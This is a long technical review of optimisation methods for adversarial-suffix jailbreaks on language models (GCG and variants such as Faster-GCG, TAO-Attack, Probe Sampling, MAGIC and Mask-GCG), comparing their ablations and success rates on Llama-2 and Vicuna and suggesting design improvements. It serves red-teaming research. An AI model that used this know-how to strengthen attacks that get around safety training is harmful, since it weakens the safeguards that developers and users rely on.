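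**Variance between runs** is the only explanation that one of the studies tested directly. In Pandya and colleagues' experiment, a single run could strongly favour either method, and averaging over runs removed most of the difference. Cardoso and colleagues saw very different final losses from parallel searches on the same feature. When Li and colleagues optimised one suffix for many requests at once, ten repetitions of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave success rates from 0.4 to 56 per cent. A study with few runs can therefore find by chance that the gradient helps or hurts. But chance is an unlikely explanation for LSGM-GCG's gains. The gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat is about 2.7 standard errors, and the gains on the other three models were of similar size.

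The three studies in which random candidates did well all measured the loss for many candidates at each step: 512 in one, 256 in another, and typically 1,024 in RAILS. Li and colleagues mostly measured 20. A large batch can compensate for a poor source of candidates. Suppose that 1 per cent of random swaps are good and that using the gradient to choose swaps raises this share to 5 per cent. If $p$ is the share of good swaps, the chance that a batch of $B$ candidates contains at least one is $1 - (1 - p)^B$.

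| Candidates per step | Random, 1% good | Gradient-chosen, 5% good |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 512 | 99.4% | almost 100% |

With 20 candidates, guiding the search with the gradient makes a successful step more than three times as likely as choosing swaps at random. With 512, both the guided and random searches almost always find a good swap. The guided search can still find a better one, since its batch contains as many good swaps as a random batch five times the size, but each further increase in batch size usually adds less. The shares of good swaps in this example are invented.

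The results for LSGM-GCG fit this explanation. Ordinary GCG gained 6 to 22 points from the larger batch and its longer shortlists, about as much as LSGM-GCG gained from the altered gradient. A better gradient and a larger batch therefore seem to be partial substitutes. The explanation is still a conjecture, because Li and colleagues did not run LSGM-GCG with 512 candidates, and none of the studies tested random candidates with a batch of 20. An experiment that tested both sources of candidates at each of several batch sizes, on one model and with repeated runs, would settle whether it is right.

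Pandya and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues both suspect that the loss changes too irregularly from one suffix to the next for a local slope to be useful, but neither group measured this irregularity. The near-zero agreement in *Faster-GCG* supports the idea within a shortlist, but the results from *ADAPT* contradict it for the vocabulary as a whole. The success of LSGM-GCG is also hard to reconcile with a loss so irregular that no gradient could help, because the method alters the backward pass without changing the loss. Part of the problem seems to lie in how the ordinary gradient combines the two routes through each block, and attack designers can change that.

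## Step length and the choice of candidates to test

An attack designer can also keep the ordinary gradient and correct each swap's linear score for the distance the swap moves. The second prediction was that corrected scores would beat raw ones, because the linear score becomes less reliable with distance. The designer then has to choose which scored swaps to test and how many, and the right choice depends partly on how reliable the scores are.

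### A quadratic correction

Let $d = E_b - E_a$ be the displacement from the current token's embedding to the replacement's, and let $g$ be the gradient at that position. The linear score is $g \cdot d$. Adding a term for curvature gives

$$q(d) = g \cdot d + \frac{M}{2}\|d\|^2$$

where $M$ is an estimate of how fast the slope changes along the way. If $M$ is at least as large as the smoothness limit $L$, the true change in loss cannot exceed $q(d)$. With a smaller $M$, $q(d)$ is only an estimate.

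When $M = 1$, a swap with a linear score of −3 and a length of 2 has $q = -3 + 2 = -1$, a predicted gain of 1. A swap with a linear score of −2 and a length of 1 has $q = -2 + 0.5 = -1.5$, a predicted gain of 1.5. The shorter swap therefore has the larger predicted gain, despite its weaker linear score. If $M$ is below two thirds, the longer swap has the larger predicted gain.

Raw scores favour distant tokens because the linear score is a product of lengths and an angle:

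$$g \cdot d = -\|g\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the displacement and the downhill direction, $-g$. At a given angle, the raw score keeps growing with distance. The corrected score instead has a best step length in each downhill direction, $\|g\|\cos\theta/M$, and predicts that any step more than twice that long will raise the loss. The best length shrinks as the gradient does, so late in a run the corrected score may predict that every available swap raises the loss.

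The correction resembles the Lipschitz-corrected greedy rule, which divides each slope by the square root of its coordinate's curvature limit. If there were a token at every distance along a direction, the search could take a step of the best length. The predicted gain would then be $(\|g\|\cos\theta)^2/(2M)$, which has the same form as the guaranteed decrease that the Lipschitz-corrected rule maximises.

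The analogy is loose, however. The Lipschitz-corrected rule allows any step length and compensates for differences in curvature between coordinates, whereas the quadratic correction assumes the same curvature everywhere and compensates for differences in step length, which the vocabulary fixes. For a language model, the value of $M$ is little more than a guess. The correction also depends on how distance is measured. Between one-hot vectors, every swap has the same length, so the quadratic term adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking only if distances are measured between embeddings and those distances differ.

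### Two published corrections

*Faster-GCG* starts from the same objection to raw scores. It argues that the linear approximation needs tokens to lie close together, whereas the embeddings of language models are scattered. Its remedy is a penalty on distance, so it ranks the tokens at each position by

$$g \cdot E_b + w\,\|E_b - E_a\|$$

and prefers the lowest values. The constant $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the quadratic correction, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance and not to its square. In terms of the angle, the penalised linear score is $-\|d\|\,(\|g\|\cos\theta - w)$. If a direction is steep enough for the bracket to be positive, a more distant token still gets a better score. The penalty therefore works mainly as a test of how steeply the loss falls per unit of distance, and it sets no best length.

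*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates direction from length. For each position, the method computes $\cos\theta$ for every token and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest values. It then samples candidates from this shortlist, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the predicted decrease, $-g \cdot d$. A temperature setting controls how strongly the sampling favours the largest predicted decreases.

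The table compares the corrections on three swaps, for a gradient of length 2, $M = 1$ and $w = 1.5$. The first two swaps come from the example above.

| Swap | Length | Cosine | Linear score | Quadratic correction | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, roughly downhill | 2 | 0.75 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Near, straight downhill | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Very near, straight downhill | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.38 | −0.1 |

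Both corrected scores rank the near swap first. The cosine alone cannot distinguish it from the very near swap, which would hardly change the loss, so Xu and colleagues need their second step.

That second step brings back some of the original problem. Suppose two tokens lie exactly downhill, at distances of 2 and 4. Their linear scores are −4 and −8, so direction-first ranking ranks the more distant token first. With the quadratic correction, the scores become −2 and 0, and the nearer token ranks first.

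Xu and colleagues justify their ranking with the smoothness inequality behind the quadratic correction. Let $\eta$ be the lowest cosine on the shortlist, and assume that it is positive. A swap with predicted decrease $S$ then has a length of at most $S/(\|g\|\eta)$, so it lowers the loss by at least

$$S - \frac{L\,S^2}{2\,\|g\|^2\eta^2}$$

Halving $\eta$ quadruples the term on the right, which is a reason to require good alignment. But the attack never estimates $L$, and the cosines may be very small in practice. If Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional embeddings pointed in random directions, the best-aligned of 32,000 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.06, and the bound would guarantee progress only for a very small $L$. The bound explains the design but doesn't show that ranking candidates by direction first works better than ranking them by the raw score.

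### Ablations with the objective held fixed

Both attacks also change the function they minimise, so their main results don't isolate the effect of the new rankings. Their ablations are more useful for this. *Faster-GCG* removed one component at a time in runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 requests, 100 steps and 256 candidates per step. Three people judged the replies by majority vote.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
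|---|---|
| Complete | 34% |
| Raw scores, no distance penalty | 20% |
| Random draws in place of strict order | 26% |
| No record of tested suffixes | 14% |
| Ordinary loss in place of the altered one | 28% |

The first four versions share one objective. Removing the distance penalty lowered success by 14 percentage points, a little over two standard errors if the runs are independent. The exact weight of the penalty mattered little over the range tested. However, the version without the penalty took its candidates strictly in order of score, the selection method that a bad ranking hurts most. No version combined raw scores with random draws, so the penalty might help less in an attack that draws at random, as GCG does.

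The penalty also brought the predicted ranking closer to the true one, but most of the disagreement remained. In a 2026 revision of the paper, final losses on five models were 8 to 23 per cent lower than GCG's, but that comparison tests all the changes to the search together.

For direction-first ranking, Xu and colleagues ran three searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same target text:

| Search | Attack success rate | Average steps |
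|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55% | 702 |
| GCG with draws weighted by raw score | 55% | 687 |
| Direction-first ranking | 65% | 620 |

The version with weighted draws serves as a control, showing that the improvement did not come from the new way of drawing. On requests where both methods succeeded, direction-first ranking also lowered the loss faster than weighted draws on raw scores. Adding direction-first ranking to MC-GCG raised success from 65 to 75 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 582 to 496.

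These gains are small and uncertain. All the success rates in the ablations are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests a test set of about 20 requests, so a gain of 10 points would be only two requests. Changing the objective made a larger difference. With direction-first ranking in place, replacing the target text and penalising refusals raised success from 65 to 100 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261.

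Random targets remove the objective from the comparison. In *Claudini*, direction-first ranking with the ordinary loss reached an average loss of 3.26, compared with 4.43 for GCG. After each method's settings were tuned, GCG did better, with an average of 3.26 compared with 3.46 for direction-first ranking. Faster-GCG did much worse than either in the untuned comparison, with an average of about 10.8. Its penalty weights, which were chosen for other models, could explain this, and so could its strict order of selection, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

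The evidence for the second prediction is therefore mixed. Correcting for length or direction helped in both sets of ablations, but the advantage of direction-first ranking disappeared after tuning on random targets. Knowing how much the distances between tokens vary would help to explain the results. If embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, long ones are far from all the others, and the distance penalty acts largely as a penalty on length.

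### Random draws and strict ranking

GCG draws tokens at random from a shortlist. This ignores the order of their scores but protects the search against errors in that order, because a good token ranked 200th is as likely to enter the candidate batch as the one ranked first.

The original version of Faster-GCG goes through the positions in turn, picking the best-scored token not yet used at each, until the batch is full. With 256 candidates and 20 positions, it tests the top 12 or 13 tokens at every position, so how far down the ranking it goes depends on the batch size, not on $k$. By default, GCG spreads its candidates over the top 256 tokens at each position.

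Testing tokens in strict order of score is worthwhile only if the scores rank them well. Within the shortlist, the raw gradient's ranking was nearly unrelated to the true one, so taking its top tokens should do about as well as drawing at random. Consistent with this, weighting the draws towards tokens with better raw scores left the success rate at 55 per cent. *Faster-GCG* says that its strict order relies on the distance penalty for the same reason. With the penalty, strict order succeeded in 34 per cent of cases and random draws in 26 per cent, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. The 2026 revision went back to random draws, weighted strongly towards the best-scored tokens.

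Strict order also makes the search deterministic, so it can loop forever once it returns to an earlier suffix. Faster-GCG prevents this by recording every suffix whose true loss it has computed, including those it didn't adopt. Before testing a candidate, it checks whether the suffix is in the record and, if so, takes the next-best token instead. This check takes almost no time compared with a forward pass.

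Removing the record lowered success from 34 to 14 per cent, the largest drop in the ablation. Yet in ordinary GCG, with 64 candidates per step and 100 steps, only 5.9 per cent of evaluations repeated an earlier one. Avoiding these repeats can hardly account for a gain of 20 percentage points. More likely, strict order makes loops far more common, so the record fixes a problem that random draws mostly avoid. An attack that already draws at random should therefore gain much less from the record.

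### Screening candidates with a small model

Since forward passes take up most of the time, another option is to let a smaller model discard the unpromising candidates. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a draft model for this, usually GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Probe Sampling changes only the part of GCG that measures losses:

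1. The search draws its $B$ candidates as usual, and the draft model computes the loss of each.
2. At the same time, the target model computes the loss of a small random sample of the candidates, the probe set.
3. The search compares the two models' rankings of the probe set and calculates an agreement score, $\alpha$.
4. It keeps the $(1 - \alpha)B/R$ candidates with the lowest draft losses, where $R$ is a fixed number.
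5. The target model computes the true loss of these candidates, and the search adopts the best suffix from them and the probe set.

The more the models agree, the fewer candidates pass the filter. Agreement varies from one suffix to the next, so the search measures it at every step. With GPT-2 as the draft model, agreement averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. This probably indicates moderate agreement, although the paper is ambiguous about the scale. Its sample code uses the ordinary rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings, but its printed formula would give 0.5 for those.

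In a typical step of the main experiments, the probe set contained 32 candidates and about 35 more passed the filter, so the target model evaluated about 67 candidates instead of 512. The time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a speed-up of 3.5 times, and from 4.8 to 2.3 seconds on Vicuna-7B, a speed-up of 2.1 times. Zhao and colleagues' highest reported speed-up for the same requests is 5.6 times, but that figure also includes simulated annealing, a separate technique that made GCG 3.4 times faster on its own.

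The method also works for harmless prompts. When Zhao and colleagues added it to AutoPrompt, the search for prompts that classify film reviews became 1.8 times faster, and accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 90.6 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues found a higher success rate with the filter than with GCG at the same number of steps. A filter that discards most of the batch untested should sometimes lose the best swap, but they suggest that it also adds useful randomness. They varied the filter's strictness on 100 validation requests. In the table, the number of candidates that pass is estimated from the average agreement, and success means the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

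| Candidates that pass the filter | Attack success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 18 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 35 | 85% | 2.6 |
| 70 | 81% | 3.0 |
| 141 | 76% | 3.4 |
| 282 | 79% | 5.2 |
| All 512 (ordinary GCG) | 66% | 9.2 |

A very strict filter clearly hurts. The peak at 35 is less certain, because with 100 requests the differences among the four weakest filters could be due to chance.

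Another of their experiments contradicts the explanation that randomness helps. They enlarged the probe set to include the whole batch, so the target model computed the true loss of all 512 candidates and the search adopted the one with the lowest loss, exactly as GCG does. Success was 87 per cent, against 66 per cent for ordinary GCG on the same requests. The filter cannot have caused that difference, since it had no effect on the choice. The two programs probably differed in some other way, which may also account for the improvement with smaller probe sets.

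Unexpectedly, the draft model with the highest average agreement, Flan-T5 at 0.61, had the lowest success rate, 57 per cent, while the one with the lowest agreement, a pruned version of Llama 2 at 0.35, had the highest, 91 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pruned model's success to its similarity to the target, but that similarity should also have made it rank the candidates more like the target. It may have succeeded partly because lower agreement lets more candidates through.

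Later comparisons support the speed-up but not the improvement in quality. The 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG* tested Probe Sampling with GPT-2 as the draft model and the recommended settings. Probe Sampling ended with a higher loss than GCG on all four models tested, for example 0.53 against 0.35 on Llama-2-7B. At equal compute, Probe Sampling did slightly better than GCG on the random targets of *Claudini*, with 4.10 against 4.43. Both results make sense if screening makes each step a little worse but allows more steps.

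### Shortlist length and batch size

The shortlist length $k$ determines how much the search relies on the gradient. If $k$ equals the size of the vocabulary, every token is eligible and GCG becomes a random search. A small $k$ limits the trials to the best-scored tokens. Random shortlists succeeded in Pandya and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the exact value of $k$ matters little when the batch is large. It should matter more when the batch is small.

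Direct evidence on the effect of $k$ is scarce. The papers on Faster-GCG, TAO-Attack and Probe Sampling contain no experiment that varies $k$ alone. The revision of *Faster-GCG* compares batch sizes of 64 and 512, but it sets $k$ to half the batch size $B$, so both probably change together. Li and colleagues also shortened the shortlists and reduced the batch size at the same time.

More is known about the batch size $B$, at least in theory. A larger batch can only improve the best candidate on average, but with diminishing returns. The table gives the average gain from the best swap in the batch, in standard deviations, assuming the effects of the eligible swaps follow a normal distribution.

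| Effect of an average swap | Best of 64 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| No change in loss | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Raises the loss by 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Raises the loss by 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Eight steps with 64 candidates each test as many candidates as one step with 512. In the first two rows, the eight small steps gain more in total, provided that the distribution stays the same. In the last row, the best of 64 candidates is usually worse than the current suffix, so the small batch makes no progress while the large one still does. Small batches should therefore work well early in a run, when many swaps help, and large ones should become necessary as improving swaps grow rare. The bell curve is only an illustration, and real effects may include a few exceptionally good swaps that make larger batches more useful.

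The available measurements are consistent with diminishing returns but don't isolate the effect of batch size. In the 2024 version of *Faster-GCG*, doubling the batch to 512 and running five times as many steps took ten times the computation and raised the success rate from 34 to 49 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 87 to 95 per cent on Vicuna-13B.

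## Which position to change at each step

An attack designer must also decide how to spread trials over the suffix. GCG draws candidates from every position at every step. Other attacks choose one position, test replacements only there, and then move to another. The third prediction was that searching all positions works better than choosing one in advance when some positions offer larger gains than others. An attack that searches one position at a time also needs an order for visiting them, and the simplest is the cyclic rule, which takes them in turn.

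### The cyclic rule in smooth problems

Nesterov's bounds of 2010 did not cover the cyclic rule. Beck and Tetruashvili (2013), in *On the Convergence of Block Coordinate Descent Type Methods*, proved the first general bounds for the cyclic rule. They need two limits on curvature. The first is $L$, the limit along any single coordinate. The second, $L_f$, limits how fast the gradient changes when all the variables move together. It lies between $L$ and $nL$, and it is large when the variables interact strongly. With steps of length $1/L_f$, the gap after $k$ complete cycles is at most

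$$\frac{4L_f(n+1)R^2}{k+8/n}$$

where $R$ bounds the distance to the minimum. For the same number of steps, the random rule's bound is roughly $2LR^2/k$. With 20 variables, the cyclic bound is therefore 42 times weaker if $L_f = L$ and 840 times weaker if $L_f = 20L$. The two rules' bounds for strongly convex functions, which Lee and Wright (2016) restate in *Random Permutations Fix a Worst Case for Cyclic Coordinate Descent*, differ by the same factors.

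Interactions weaken the cyclic bound because each step in a cycle changes the slopes that later steps use. The proof compares the slope at each step with the slope that the same variable had at the start of the cycle, and $L_f$ limits the difference. The bound assumes the worst case at every step, so the true speed could be much better. In a numerical example, Beck and Tetruashvili found that the cyclic rule could outperform the random one despite its weaker bound.

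Sun and Ye (2016) showed in *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent* that the cyclic rule really can be this slow. Their example is the function

$$f(x) = \delta\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2) + (1-\delta)\,(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2$$

with a small $\delta$. It is steep in the direction that changes the sum of the variables and nearly flat in all others. The first exact minimisation along a coordinate brings the sum close to zero, and every later step then has a simple form. If the previous step changed $x_j$, the next one sets

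$$x_i \leftarrow (1-\delta)\,x_i + \delta\,x_j$$

Each variable moves slightly towards the one that changed just before it, and the errors shrink as positive and negative values average out. In a fixed order, a variable always averages with the same neighbour, so a positive error in one part of the cycle takes a long time to cancel a negative error in another. Random selection keeps changing which variables are averaged together.

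Sun and Ye proved that the cyclic rule needs at least about $n^2/40$ times as many steps as the random rule on this function. That is 10 times as many with 20 variables and 25,000 times as many with 1,000. A different fixed order doesn't help, because swapping variables leaves the function unchanged. Changing the function slightly doesn't help either. But in their experiments with dozens of families of random functions, the gaps between the two rules were much smaller, and the cyclic rule was slow mainly where the variables interacted strongly.

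Shuffling the order before each cycle solves the problem. Lee and Wright proved that with reshuffling, each cycle multiplies the expected gap on this function by about $1-2\delta$. This rate matches that of random selection and hardly depends on the number of variables. In their experiments with 100 variables, reshuffling and random selection were both much faster than a fixed order, and reshuffling was clearly faster than random selection for the larger of two values of $\delta$. On a function without one dominant steep direction, the fixed and reshuffled orders performed about equally well.

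*On the Worst-Case Analysis of Cyclic Block Coordinate Descent type Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar advantage for random choice in an accelerated method with two blocks of variables. After four updates, the computed worst-case bound was 0.144 for alternating between the blocks and 0.105 for choosing one at random. Every fixed sequence had a higher bound than random choice. The paper suggests that for any sequence fixed in advance, one can construct a function on which that sequence does badly.

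A fixed order also works better on some problems. *When Cyclic Coordinate Descent Outperforms Randomized Coordinate Descent* (Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the variables form two equal groups and interact only across the groups. With 20 variables, each cycle in the long run cuts the distance to the minimum to 1 per cent of its previous value. Twenty random steps cut it only to about 40 per cent, even measured by the average position of many runs. The interactions are so weak that one update brings a variable close to its optimal value, but 20 random draws miss any given variable 36 per cent of the time.

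More generally, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the cyclic rule is at least twice as fast in the long run on every quadratic with this two-group structure, if the order suits the structure. The cyclic rule is also strictly faster, in any order, when no pair of variables has a positive interaction coefficient and all the variables are linked, directly or through others. In Sun and Ye's example, every interaction coefficient is positive and close to the largest possible value.

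None of these theorems applies to tokens, but they suggest that a fixed order is risky when positions interact strongly. In the earlier result on random potential games, however, a fixed order was as fast on average as any other. Reshuffling takes almost no computation, so there is little reason not to use it in an attack that visits one position at a time.

### Attacks that take the positions in turn

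Several token attacks nevertheless use a fixed order. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Wallace and colleagues searched from left to right, keeping a few of the best partly updated sequences. ARCA, which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2023, also changes one token at a time and can change tokens in the output as well as the prompt. Zou and colleagues thought that a version of ARCA that searched all positions at once would probably improve on GCG, but they did not build one.

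*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) attacked a diffusion language model and replaced GCG's random draws with a fixed order. Such a model starts with every token of its reply hidden and fills them in over several steps, in principle in any order. The search goes through the suffix from the first position to the last. At each position it computes the gradient, measures the loss of every token on the shortlist, and adopts the best one only if it lowers the loss. The search ends when a complete pass changes nothing.

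Xie and colleagues say that sequential search converges significantly faster than random draws because one pass through the suffix can change many tokens. The advantage is less obvious when the methods are compared by number of loss evaluations. With 20 positions and shortlists of 256 tokens, one pass takes 5,120 evaluations and changes at most 20 tokens. GCG uses the same number of evaluations for ten steps, which change one token each. But each GCG swap is the best of 512 drawn from the whole suffix, whereas each swap in the sequential search is the best of 256 at one position. Which method lowers the loss more depends on how the good swaps are distributed.

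The stopping rule also affects what we can infer about a model from an attack. Xie and colleagues used their search to estimate how well an attacker can control different parts of a reply by LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time when the target was at the start of the reply and 2 per cent when it began at the thirtieth token. They treat GCG as an upper limit on such control. However, a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a suffix far from the best one, as it did in the two-token example. The difference between 33 and 2 per cent is therefore better evidence than the 2 per cent alone, because they used the same search for both targets.

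### AutoPrompt against GCG

Zou and colleagues compared AutoPrompt, which chooses one position in advance at each step, with GCG, which searches all positions. Both methods used the same number of positions, shortlist length, batch size and number of steps. In the hardest test, the model had to produce a given string of 3 to 44 tokens exactly. In the other tests, any reply that made a reasonable attempt at the request counted as a success.

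| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| One suffix per request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for many requests, tested on new ones | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix for many requests, tested on new ones | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

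The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt is very large for exact strings and almost vanishes for requests to Vicuna. An easy task hides differences between optimisers because many suffixes with a moderate loss already succeed, while exact strings need a much lower loss. For exact strings on Vicuna, AutoPrompt ended with an average loss of 0.5 and GCG with 0.1. If these are averages per target token, as their size suggests, the chance of sampling the whole of an average-length string (16 tokens) is about 1 in 3,000 at a loss of 0.5 and about 1 in 5 at a loss of 0.1.

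The results for requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat are less certain. With 100 requests per method, the difference between 45 and 56 per cent is only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference between 35 and 84 per cent in the last row is larger, but each figure comes from a single suffix. When Li and colleagues repeated this kind of optimisation with GCG on the same model, success rates varied widely, so luck could account for much of that difference.

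The equal batch sizes also put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. A shortlist of 256 tokens allows only 256 different swaps at one position, so at least half of a batch of 512 must be repeats if the program used both settings as stated. GCG draws from 5,120 swaps, so only about 5 per cent of its batch are repeats. But this disadvantage is unlikely to explain a gap of 54 to 63 percentage points on exact strings, because a much smaller batch with shorter shortlists lowered GCG's exact-match rate by at most 22 points in Li and colleagues' tests.

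The rule for accepting swaps may also contribute to AutoPrompt's poor result. GCG can adopt a swap that raises the loss, but this rarely matters while some of the 20 positions still offer an improvement. A search that follows the same rule at a single position has to raise the loss whenever it picks a position where no swap lowers it. If AutoPrompt did this in the comparison, part of its poor result came from wasted steps. Keeping the old token when no swap lowers the loss would prevent those steps and make the comparison fairer.

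### How 512 trials cover 20 positions

At the default settings, the shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and GCG makes 512 draws from them. The chance that at least one draw is among the best 1 per cent is

$$1 - 0.99^{512} \approx 99.4\%$$

GCG draws only about 26 swaps per position, but that is enough to find a very good one almost every time. It has only about a 10 per cent chance of testing the single best swap.

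A search that picks one position at random can test all 256 tokens on that position's shortlist with half as many forward passes. Any particular swap then has a 1 in 20 chance of being tested, the same as if the search had picked 256 different swaps at random from the whole suffix. For the same number of trials, the two methods therefore find equally many good swaps on average, but the number varies more when the search picks a single position if the good swaps are concentrated at a few positions.

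The best 51 swaps make up the top 1 per cent. A search that picks one position at random has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of them if they are scattered randomly across positions, 20 per cent if they are spread over only four positions, and 5 per cent if they are all at one. In the last case, a search that picks the right position finds all 51 but can adopt only one. GCG has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one, however the swaps are distributed.

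The size of the gains also matters. In the next table, every position has the same number of useful tokens on its shortlist, and all other swaps leave the loss unchanged. The last two columns give the average decrease in loss per step.

| Gain from a useful token | Useful tokens per position | One position, 256 trials | All positions, 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every position | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
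| 1 at every position | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 at one position, 0.1 at the other 19 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1 at one position, 0.1 at the other 19 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

In the first row, fixing one position does better even with half as many forward passes. Testing every token in one shortlist is certain to find its useful token, whereas 512 draws scattered across positions miss all 20 useful tokens 13 per cent of the time. In the second row, the two searches make equal progress per step, so fixing one position does better at equal compute. It also does better at equal compute in the third row, where two of its steps take as many forward passes as one step of the other search and gain about 0.29 if the second step gains as much as the first.

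Searching all positions is clearly better only in the last row. So when the batch covers only a tenth of the shortlists, uneven gains are not enough for the third prediction to hold. The best position also needs several good tokens, so that a sparse sample is likely to include one. Testing every swap would gain 1 in all four rows but would take 5,120 forward passes per step.

The exact-string results suggest that real losses often resemble the last row, where many positions offer little improvement and a few have several good tokens. If AutoPrompt's steps often raised the loss, that would also mean that many positions had little to gain. The comparison recorded only final results, so finding out how many such positions there are would take a separate measurement.

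### Filtering positions by the sign of a gradient

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* proposes MAGIC, a method that searches some of the positions instead of one or all. At each position, the gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including the current one. MAGIC allows changes only at positions where the current token's entry is positive. The reasoning is that a positive entry means the loss would fall if the current token's weight were reduced, so these are the tokens worth replacing.

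The evidence for this rule is the 1,000-step run in which the best swaps mostly replaced tokens with positive entries. Interpreting that result also requires knowing what share of the suffix's tokens had positive entries. If 80 per cent did, choosing positions at random would also put 80 per cent of the swaps on those tokens.

The rule itself also has a problem. The linear score of a swap is the new token's entry minus the current token's entry. Adding the same number to every entry at a position doesn't change this difference or the predicted gain of any swap, but it can change the sign of the current token's entry.

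| Position | Current token's entry | Lowest entry | Best linear score | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Keeps it |
| B | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | Drops it |
| B, with 0.5 added to all entries | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | Keeps it |

The filter keeps position A and drops position B, even though the best swap at B has the larger predicted gain. Adding 0.5 to every entry at B reverses the decision without changing the predicted gain of any swap.

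The entries of a real model could shift in the same way. Suppose a developer added one vector $v$ to every embedding in the table and made the model subtract $v$ before its first layer. The model would give the same output for every text, and every swap would keep its effect and linear score. But each entry at position $i$ would change by $g_i \cdot v$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that position's embedding. The filter could then select different positions in two models that behave identically.

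The sign can still be a useful guide. If the entries at each position average about zero, a positive entry marks a token that is worse than average by the gradient's estimate, and replacing it tends to have a larger predicted gain. Subtracting the average entry at each position before checking the sign would remove the dependence on $v$. The block gap $G_i$, the largest predicted gain at a position, doesn't depend on $v$ either, and the attack can calculate it without another pass through the model. A filter that kept the positions with the largest gaps would be closer to the greedy rule, but it would also rely more heavily on the linear score, which predicts the effects of individual swaps poorly.

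If none of the current tokens in the suffix has a positive entry, the filter leaves no position to change, and the published pseudocode does not handle this case.

The experiments do not test the filter alone, because MAGIC also changes several tokens in each candidate. However, they include an attack by Jia and colleagues that combines several swaps without a filter, so comparing it with MAGIC gives an indirect ablation of the filter. The MAGIC paper uses the attack's original name, I-GCG. It is called MC-GCG here, for multi-coordinate GCG, because some papers also use I-GCG for LSGM-GCG. The table gives success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 50 requests, with two additional techniques switched on or off: a reworded target and a starting suffix taken from an earlier success.

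| Target | Starting suffix | GCG | MC-GCG (I-GCG) | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 54% | 72% | 74% |
| Reworded | Standard | 82% | 62% | 64% |
| Standard | From an earlier success | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Reworded | From an earlier success | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The success counts of MAGIC and MC-GCG never differ by more than one request in 50. Changing several tokens together could therefore account for nearly all of MAGIC's gain over GCG, although MAGIC and MC-GCG combine tokens in different ways. In the second row, both score 18 to 20 percentage points below GCG.

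The filter might still save steps. MAGIC took fewer steps on average than MC-GCG in three of the four settings, for example 334 against 418 with the standard target and starting suffix. In the fourth, with the reworded target and the standard starting suffix, it took slightly more, 474 against 453. Again, the different ways of combining tokens could explain these differences.

The paper also gives conflicting success rates for MAGIC on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The introduction reports a rise from 54 to 80 per cent, but the abstract and the tables give 74 per cent, a difference of three successes in 50 requests. The reported speed-up of 1.5 times comes entirely from taking fewer steps, since each step takes 8.9 seconds with or without MAGIC. Excluding positions does not reduce the number of forward passes per step, because the method still fills a batch of 512. Adding MAGIC to Probe Sampling left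 success at 60 per cent and reduced the running time by only 5 per cent.

### How many positions matter

A search could also need fewer trials if it ignored positions that have little effect on the loss. Stich and colleagues' analysis of smooth problems suggests that it could need far fewer if only a few positions mattered.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) estimates which positions in an adversarial suffix are needed. It multiplies the embedding at each position by a mask value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts these values along with the tokens, and a penalty on their average pushes the values at unneeded positions towards 0. The method changes tokens with high values more often and deletes those with low values. If a deletion raises the loss, it restores the token.

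Few positions were unnecessary. The table shows the share of the suffix that Mask-GCG removed when Mu and colleagues applied it to GCG, using 50 requests and 250 steps.

| Model | 20-token suffix | 30-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Average | 4.1% | 7.5% |

On average, the method removed less than one token from a 20-token suffix and about two from a 30-token suffix, although in one case it cut 30 tokens to 18. At 20 tokens, the average success rate was 77 per cent both with and without the mask. At 30 tokens, it was 78 per cent with the mask and 81 per cent without it, which is within the margin of error. Punctuation and function words tended to get low mask values. These results fit Cherepanova and Zou's finding that deleting a single token usually stopped a finished prompt from working.

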